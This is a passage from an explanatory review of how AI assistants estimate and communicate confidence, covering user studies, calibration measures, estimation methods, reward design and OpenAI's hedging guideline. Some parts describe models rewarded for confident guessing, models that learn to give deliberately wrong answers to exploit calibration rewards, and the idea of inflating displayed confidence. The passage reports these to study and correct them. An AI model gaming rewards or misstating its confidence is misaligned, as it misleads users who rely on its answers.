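In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers with altered wording. The researchers prompted each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its actual confidence. They also varied the length of the answers. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave the answer and the stated confidence with no reasons.

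Users believed answers more with each step up in stated confidence. They also believed short explanations more than bare statements, and long explanations more than short ones. Yet users were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read the long explanations (AUC 0.54) than when they read the bare statements (0.57). The longer versions also contained more reasons, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of offering an explanation.

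Prompting can also easily lead a model to produce unfounded doubts. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When prompted to be unsure, it answered that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A hedge is therefore no more informative than a confident statement unless the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

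To estimate the effect of wording that reflects a model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match it. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when confidence was up to 65 percent, "somewhat sure" from there to 75 percent, and "sure" above that. Users' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models (last column of the table). With GPT-4o, users' calibration error fell below the model's own because the model was somewhat underconfident on these questions.

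This result comes from a simulation, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. Users' results averaged over all the cut-offs tried for GPT-3.5 were still better than with ordinary explanations (AUC 0.649, calibration error 0.203). But no participant used an assistant whose wording was consistently reliable, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording or start to ignore it.

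The matched wording also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across both experiments, participants agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful only helps someone who can act on it, for example by looking the answer up or leaving the question open, and this task was not designed to allow either.

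Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be one cause of overconfident explanations. Developers commonly train models towards answers that human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. If this is the cause, rewarding what raters like also rewards explanations that users trust more than they should. All three models in the study are now old, and current ones would get many more of these questions right. That should reduce users' overestimates, but it gives no reason to think that length impresses readers any less.

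### The user's own confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people pick up an AI's level of confidence along with its answers. Their 270 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, rating their confidence in each one from 51 to 100 percent. The AI was a statistical classifier, not a chatbot, and displayed its confidence as a number. It was right 80 percent of the time, and its average confidence was also 80 percent. The participants' own predictions were right 64 percent of the time.

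In the middle stage, when participants worked with the AI, they still recorded their own prediction and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's. Any change in their confidence was therefore a change in its general level rather than a reaction to one piece of advice. Their confidence moved towards the AI's, which was 80 percent. The average gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations during this stage, and was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start once the AI was gone. Some participants became more confident and others less, but their accuracy did not change.

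Half the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. In the middle stage, the shift in confidence was 0.32 standard deviations with this feedback and 0.53 without it. In the final stage, people who had received feedback showed no reliable shift from their starting confidence. People who can compare their confidence with their own results have less reason to adopt the AI's. The shift did not differ reliably according to whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made it alone while the participant watched.

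A well-calibrated AI can therefore make its users worse calibrated. Someone who is right 64 percent of the time and 72 percent confident is overconfident by 8 points. If working with the AI raises her confidence to 78 percent, a level justified by the AI's accuracy but not by her own, she becomes overconfident by 14 points. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Across participants, confidence was weakly related to accuracy in the first stage, but the relationship disappeared in the later stages.

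When the AI acted as an advisor, participants with worse calibration were more likely to reject its correct predictions and less likely to accept its wrong ones, and their final accuracy was lower. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive self-confidence, which fits the earlier finding that people who are sure of their own answer take less advice. So an AI that sounds confident could lead some users to rely more on themselves when they shouldn't.

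Practice might have caused a similar shift in people's confidence, since no group answered all 120 questions without the AI. The AI's average confidence was also the same for all participants. A stronger test would vary the AI's confidence and measure whether users' confidence fell as well as rose with it.

### Declining to answer

People who feel surer may also answer questions they should leave open. Shaw and Nave found that people with access to a chatbot were more confident, but did not measure whether they would decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants.

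The study asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Few people remember such details, and online text rarely mentions them. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. When asked what vehicle a character in an Italian comedy drives, it named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical nature. The character drives a Toyota. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

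In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. The live AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers. In that experiment, people without AI declined 44 percent of the questions, and people with it declined 3 percent.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fourth experiment, they saw a reminder of this at every question. The fifth kept the reminder but displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request. The table gives percentages of all questions.

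| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Third | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Fourth | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Fourth | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fifth | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Fifth | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given alone. The scoring may exaggerate this loss. "A car" counted as correct on the vehicle question, so a vague guess could be marked right where the AI's more specific answer was marked wrong. That would not affect the figures for how often people declined to answer.

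Only the third experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. People presumably report low confidence when they decline to answer, which would lower the average for those without AI. But even if they had reported zero confidence on every question they declined, their confidence in the answers they did give would have averaged only about 36.

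With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 percent without AI and 73.5 percent with it. Under the payment rule, answering was a good bet only if the chance of being right was above 50 percent, so it must have looked like one to people who were 73.5 percent confident. But the figures in the table imply an average loss of about 6 cents per question with AI, compared with about 1 cent without it. They may have cared about the money but lost it because they misjudged how likely they were to be right.

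Money helped somewhat. It reduced the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in the third experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the fourth. It also made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. In the fifth experiment, this happened even though users hadn't sought out the advice, which matters for products such as search engines that display AI answers by default.

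Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was wrong, participants could not have been delegating sensibly when they declined to answer less often. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so using its answers could still be reasonable, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. If the assistant is usually right, declining less often can mean giving more correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this case, or any subject other than film trivia. When they put the same six questions to leading models in July 2026, those models often answered correctly.

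The experiments also don't show how much the wording mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But they compared people who could see the AI's answers with people who had no AI, and never varied how sure the answers sounded. If the assistant had offered the Fiat as a guess, or replied that it didn't know, more people might have been willing to say they didn't know.

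## Getting a confidence estimate worth stating

Before the assistant can tell the house buyer how far to trust its £2,600 figure, it needs to estimate its own chance of being right. For a quantity, this is the chance that the true value falls within a stated range, such as £2,200 to £3,000. Developers can get such an estimate from a language model in several ways, but any of them can fail so badly that the user would be better off without it.

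### Judging an estimate

Suppose an advisor answers 100 questions, states 90 percent confidence in each answer, and gets 75 right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

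Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Each right answer here adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the advisor's average score is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21.

The third measure is the AUC used earlier, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, a researcher moves a cut-off through every level of confidence and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong ones. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This advisor gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUC is 0.5.

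If the advisor said "75 percent" every time, its calibration error would fall to zero, but the user would not know which answers to check, as with the constant "80 percent" in the earlier example. A more useful advisor might say "95 percent" on 60 answers and get 57 right, and "45 percent" on the other 40 and get 18 right.

| What the advisor says | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
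| 90 percent every time | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 75 percent every time | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 95 percent on 60 answers, 45 percent on 40 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

All three advisors are equally accurate, but a user who checks only the last one's 40 doubtful answers will find 22 of its 25 errors.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the advisor states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

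Each measure has limits. Calibration error does not measure discrimination, and it depends on how the researcher draws the bands, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one band cancel out. AUC depends only on the order of the numbers, so it would not change if the advisor halved them all. The Brier score depends on the difficulty of the questions, so a developer should compare it with p(1 − p), where p is now the advisor's overall accuracy. An advisor that stated p for every answer would get this score.

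### Four sources of confidence

The probabilities that a model assigns to its next tokens, which are words or parts of words, can be used as a confidence estimate, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. They take almost no extra computation because the model already produces them, but many commercial providers don't reveal them. They also tend to be too high. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters on facts such as where a person died, and most were overconfident. Subtracting the probability of the second-choice answer from that of the first choice cut the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.086 to 0.040.

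Token probabilities are less useful as confidence estimates in ordinary chatbot use. In free text, a claim's probability is split among its possible wordings. And when a model reasons before answering, the reasoning has usually already determined the answer, so the final tokens get very high probabilities even if the answer was in doubt earlier.

A developer who can see only the text can ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Eight answers cost about eight times as much as one, and the scores are coarse. With four answers, the share that agree can only be 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) reports a median AUC of 0.71 for agreement among eight answers per question, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three sets of exam questions. The researchers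 reached 0.78 with only four answers by combining other signals, including how close the text of the model's reasoning came to each candidate answer.

Agreement between repeated answers is a poor guide to confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. If the assistant always assumes an uninsulated loft, it may give the buyer £2,600 eight times out of eight. Rewording the question catches some of these errors. When Kissling and colleagues averaged confidence over five phrasings, the calibration error of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.114 to 0.034. But the model may still make the same false assumption under every phrasing.

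Asking the model for a number is the simplest method. It adds only a few words to the answer and works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer and may have little to do with accuracy.

The last option is to train a separate predictor. Researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, record its internal activity, and fit a small program, called a probe, that uses this activity to estimate the chance that an answer is right. A probe takes little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers graded right or wrong, and each new version of the model needs a new probe. Some developers instead train a second language model to judge the first one's answers, which means paying to run both.

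Predictors of this kind often do worse on unfamiliar questions. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared designs under matched conditions. Probes that used raw internal activity were hard to beat on the kind of question they were trained on, but those that used compressed versions of it held up better on other kinds.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared several methods on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed, and rewarded only right answers. After this training, it answered 63 percent of such questions correctly, and an average of 54 percent across six other sets that ranged from trivia to mathematics.

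| Source of confidence | Calibration error, familiar questions | AUC, familiar questions | Calibration error, other questions | AUC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Number stated by the model | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second language model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The stated number's calibration error equals the model's error rate, which is the result a model would get by claiming 100 percent every time. Token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated, but they separated right from wrong answers better than any other method on familiar questions. Every method that could separate them at all did so less well on other questions.

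### What self-reported confidence measures

Larger models can do much better when asked for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

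Someone who guessed among the four options and always said "25 percent" would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. An accurate model can easily beat that score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 percent of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating that figure every time. Its actual score was clearly better, but the mix of questions helped. A model can do well on this test by stating high confidence on calculations and low confidence on kiosks, but most users' questions don't divide so neatly.

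Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation. Newer models did not always improve on older ones, as Flash-Lite's poor score shows. A developer therefore has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

The format in which a model answers also affects how much certainty it expresses. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. The evidence supports only "it might be". On 300 such stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14 percent of the time when it completed a sentence, 27 percent when it could reply "I don't know", and 80 percent when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

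Mazzaccara and colleagues then strengthened 20 features of the model's internal activity that were linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences but only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings. However, they tested only one model, with its reasoning turned off, and asked for the rating without first asking for an answer, so it is not entirely clear what the ratings referred to. The result is a good reason to compare a model's numerical ratings with the confidence it expresses in words, but weak evidence that ratings are worse in general.

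Even varied and plausible confidence estimates may measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice before it gave the rating.

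The rating predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. If the rating were purely an estimate of correctness, one might expect it to predict both about equally well, as token probabilities did. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better (AUC 0.62 to 0.80) than numeric ratings did (0.51 to 0.68).

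The gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some cut-off. Its confidence would then predict very well whether it answers, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the confidence ratings that token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49).

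That test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer, which is doubtful for models that reason first. In those models, the rating separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. It may be the best signal from a reasoning model that takes little compute, even though it partly measures the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found that stated confidence added information to their other signals in only 6 of 18 settings. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats the raw number as one noisy observation, which seems right.

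### Why training produces overconfidence

Models are often better calibrated after their first stage of training than after later stages. In the first stage, they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the training penalises probabilities that don't match the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards, and less closely afterwards.

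One cause is that graders tend to prefer answers that sound sure. A human rater who can't check an answer is as open to the confidence heuristic as any other reader. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders also sometimes accept confident wrong answers. They suggest that "I don't know" may score lower under the WildBench benchmark's scoring guide than a passable answer that contains invented facts.

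Another cause is that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right improves the expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

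Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. They also had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so the models would have scored lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

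One proposal is to tell the model the penalty for an error. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold for answering. A model with a chance p of being right then gains an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. To encourage answers only above 75 percent confidence, a test should therefore deduct three points for each error.

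This argument shows that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of today's overconfidence results from that scoring. Damani and colleagues provide some direct evidence. When they trained their model on right-or-wrong rewards, the calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on unfamiliar questions. On familiar questions it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed near certainty.

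### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues then trained the same model with a reward that also depended on its stated confidence. The training repeats these steps over 20,000 questions:

1. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A program compares the answer with the correct one and records an outcome of 1 or 0.
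3. The program calculates the reward, which is outcome − (confidence − outcome)².
4. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the question and makes the kind of attempt that earned more reward more likely in future.

A right answer at 90 percent confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90 percent confidence and −0.01 at 10 percent. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right.

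With the new reward, the calibration error on familiar questions fell to 0.03, the AUC was 0.69, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 62 percent. On the six other sets, the AUC was 0.68 and accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary reward, but the calibration error was still 0.21. An average gap of 21 points between stated confidence and accuracy is too large for a user to take the stated confidence at face value. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward and a second language model both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the second model had a better AUC (0.78 against 0.67).

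The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers dropped the analysis from the specially trained model's answers, its calibration error on familiar questions rose only to 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the ordinarily trained model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. So just prompting a model to analyze its uncertainty is unlikely to improve its calibration much.

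Small changes to the reward can teach a model to give wrong answers deliberately. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets a perfect score, while an honest answer at 75 percent loses 0.19 on average. Adding a point for correctness fixes this with some scoring rules but not others. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is still worse than the zero for a deliberate error. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models did learn to exploit such loopholes on practical datasets. They also worked out which rewards are safe, and designed some that push a model towards underconfidence or overconfidence.

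### Models from late 2026

Recent results suggest that leading models now decline to answer more often. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent on its knowledge benchmark in September, compared with 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher, so the drop did not come only from refusing more questions.

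*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not know the answer to. If a model knew 60 answers out of 100, a rate of 92 percent would mean about 37 wrong answers and 3 refusals, and 51 percent would mean about 20 of each. The Next Web (2026) reports much lower rates in OpenAI's own tests, where they fell from 12.2 to 4.2 percent, but rates from different tests are not comparable.

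A low rate also doesn't make a model useful. The lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 1 percent, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, which must be declining almost every question it can't answer correctly. These figures also measure only whether a model answers, not whether the answers it marks "80 percent" are right 80 percent of the time.

### When an estimate is too poor to show

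A developer can decide whether to show an estimate by testing it on questions that resemble the ones users ask and have known answers. A reasonable rule is to show a separate confidence for each answer only if it meets two conditions:

- Its Brier score is reliably lower than p(1 − p), the score for stating the advisor's average accuracy every time.
- At each level of confidence that users will see, the advisor's actual accuracy is within about ten points of the stated figure.

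The ten-point limit is a judgement call, though Kissling and colleagues also treat an average gap below 0.1 as good calibration. An advisor for medical or legal questions might need a stricter limit.

An estimate that fails may be repairable. The developer can group the test answers by their raw confidence and replace each level with the accuracy observed there, so that a "90 percent" that is right 75 times in 100 becomes "75 percent". The developer then needs to confirm the correction on new questions. This can fix calibration, but it won't make the estimate better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which AUC measures. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the probe had a Brier score of 0.24 on familiar questions, slightly worse than the 0.23 for always stating the average accuracy, and its AUC was so low that correction could improve it little. Token probabilities scored far worse,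 at 0.36, but had the highest AUC, so they would be the better candidate for repair.

The test also needs enough answers at each level. If 75 of 100 answers marked "75 percent" are right, the true accuracy could easily be eight points higher or lower. With 20 answers, the margin is about 19 points. A developer with a small test set should therefore use only two or three levels.

If the estimate still fails, the advisor can state its record on that type of question, such as "I get about three in four questions like this right". This gives the user a fair idea of the risk without suggesting that the advisor knows which answers are wrong. If nobody has tested the advisor on that type of question, it should not put a number on its confidence. It could tell the house buyer that it has no record of how accurate its heating estimates are, and that this one assumes an uninsulated loft.

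## Deciding when to state uncertainty, and how much

An assistant that can estimate its own accuracy still has to decide when to mention uncertainty. A house buyer will soon skip the caveats if every sentence has one, but without any, she can't tell that the assistant got the floor area from her but guessed the state of the loft.

### OpenAI's guideline

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and includes a guideline on expressing uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is that a model should state uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The model should be more explicit when it is less sure and when a wrong answer could do more harm. The guideline also ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

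1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A hedge makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer less bad. One of OpenAI's examples uses MD5 hashes, 32-character strings that a fixed formula computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may well get it right, and adding "if I remember correctly" to the right answer counts as a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, so the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. Putting "I believe" in front of an invented hash still breaks OpenAI's guideline.

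How sure a model must be before it drops the hedge depends on the value of each outcome, not just their ranking. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point if stated plainly and 0.8 if hedged, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point if hedged and 3 if stated plainly. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns an average of 4p − 3 points as a plain statement and 1.8p − 1 with a hedge. The model should therefore answer plainly above 91 percent, hedge between 56 and 91 percent, and decline below 56 percent. If a wrong answer stated plainly loses 30 points instead of 3, as it might in medicine, the model should hedge up to 99 percent.

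These details come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The second, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being "clear about capabilities and limits", so the current guidance may differ. The guidance describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do.

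### When checking pays

Often the behaviour that a warning should change is checking. Suppose a check costs c and always reveals an error, while an error the user doesn't catch costs L. If the answer has a chance p of being right, skipping the check costs her (1 − p) × L on average. Checking pays when this is more than c, which means when

p < 1 − c/L

Suppose finding out about the loft takes £10 worth of the buyer's time. If a wrong heating figure would lead her to overbid by £200, she should check any answer with less than a 1 − 10/200 = 95 percent chance of being right. If she only wants a rough budget for her first month and an error would cost her £20, the threshold is 1 − 10/20 = 50 percent. An answer that is 80 percent likely to be right therefore needs a warning in the first case but not in the second.

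Suppose she asks 100 such questions. The assistant hedges 40 of its answers and states the other 60 plainly. It is right in 78 percent of the hedged answers and 98 percent of the plain ones. The table shows her total expected loss.

| What she checks | Each missed error costs £200 | Each missed error costs £20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £2,000 | £200 |
| Everything | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Only the hedged answers | £640 | £424 |

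When £200 is at stake, checking only the hedged answers saves her £360 compared with checking everything. But checking them when only £20 is at stake would more than double her losses, because even the doubtful answers are good enough for her purpose.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only half of them, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(0.5 × L), which is 90 percent when an error costs £200. When an error costs £20, the threshold is zero and checking is never worthwhile. Cheaper checks raise the threshold. If the assistant tells the buyer that the seller's energy certificate lists the insulation, and reading it takes only £2 worth of her time, she should check any answer that is less than 99 percent likely to be right when £200 is at stake. Advice on how to check can therefore help her as much as a better estimate of p.

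The assistant may know p, but the user usually knows more about c and L, so the assistant can ask what the figure is for or give an answer that covers both cases: "£2,600 is fine for a rough budget, but it's worth confirming the insulation before you base an offer on it." Some uncertainty is worth stating even when no check is possible. Nobody can look up what gas will cost in eight years, but a buyer who knows the figure is a guess can keep some money in reserve.

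### Why hedging everything fails

A developer worried about errors might make the assistant hedge all 100 answers. The buyer would then know only that each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, the assistant's average. With £200 at stake, her best option would be to check everything, which would cost £1,000 instead of the £640 it would cost if only the 40 weak answers were hedged. If the assistant hedged 40 of its strong answers as well as the weak ones, and she checked every hedged answer, her cost would be £880.

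If an AI advisor hedges every answer, few users will check them all. They are more likely to ignore the hedges, and so catch none of the errors, or to trust every answer less, and so rely on the advisor too little. OpenAI's guideline also treats empty hedging as a fault. Under it, a model asked why one company wants to buy another should separate the reported reasons from possible ones, not reply that it's hard to say and all just speculation. In March 2026 OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to cut both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

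*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a blanket warning and two other ways to make people more careful. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw advice with the warning, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or guidance that left out the direct answer.

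The changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. On the logic questions, however, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, which counts against the claim that general warnings never work. This may be because a warned reader can recheck a logical argument but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. But the result rests on two logic questions, and participants saw the disclaimer only a few times. Chatbot users see similar warnings every day and may no longer notice them.

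### Marking the doubtful claim

A user who reads only that "some details may be inaccurate" doesn't know which details to check. When an answer has a substantial uncertain part, OpenAI suggests putting a qualifier near that part or at the end. It also suggests phrases that name the source of the doubt, such as "if my information is up to date". Such phrases show the user what kind of check would help.

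Suppose an AI advisor gives a home buyer a heating estimate that depends on three claims: the floor area (95 percent likely to be right), the boiler's efficiency (95 percent) and the lack of loft insulation (70 percent). If the claims are independent and the estimate is right only if all three are, its chance of being right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 63 percent, which is lower than for any single claim. If the buyer confirms that the loft is uninsulated, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The advisor should tell her that the estimate is uncertain and that the loft is the main reason.

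How an advisor should state its uncertainty also depends on how it distributes probability among the alternatives. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) compares two models that each give a 40 percent chance to the right option on a multiple-choice question. The first splits 58 percent between two wrong options, and the second puts 39 percent on "I don't know". The first model should name the rival answers so that the user can compare them. The second should say that its answer is a weak guess and that it has little other information.

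Marking doubtful passages has had mixed results in experiments. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, some types of highlighting and verbal hedges helped people rely on a model appropriately and others didn't. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words affected reliance less than the other two changes tested, and it gave people a worse impression of the advice.

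*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing an AI's uncertainty. The 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prewritten GPT-4o-mini answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, the third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each, and the fourth saw shading over individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

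| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI (percent) | Final answer correct (percent) | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4 | 65.7 | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7 | 61.7 | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9 | 64.6 | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 73.0 | 64.8 | 4.16 |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more, both when it was right (89 percent, compared with 83 percent with no display) and when it was wrong (57 percent, compared with 52 percent). Perhaps readers took the unshaded words as confirmed. The shading was based on token probabilities, which depend on wording as well as facts.

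People who saw uncertainty marked on the AI's reasoning steps searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent for those who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues present this as a shift away from independent checking. But in the same study, people who saw the marked steps searched on 16 percent of questions when the AI was right and 34 percent when it was wrong, so they may mainly have skipped searches they didn't need. They still agreed with about half the wrong answers, as did people who saw no uncertainty.

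The experiment doesn't establish how finely to mark uncertainty, because the displays differed in both their design and how the researchers obtained the estimates. The researchers also deliberately kept high-confidence estimates for wrong answers, since models often produce them. Developers should therefore test the estimates for individual claims before displaying them, as they would for whole answers, and mark claims or assumptions that users can check rather than single words.

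### The case for shifting stated confidence

All this assumes that the assistant should state its actual confidence. But people often give advice too little weight, so a developer might display 80 percent when the assistant's confidence is 70, hoping that users will then change their views as much as they should.

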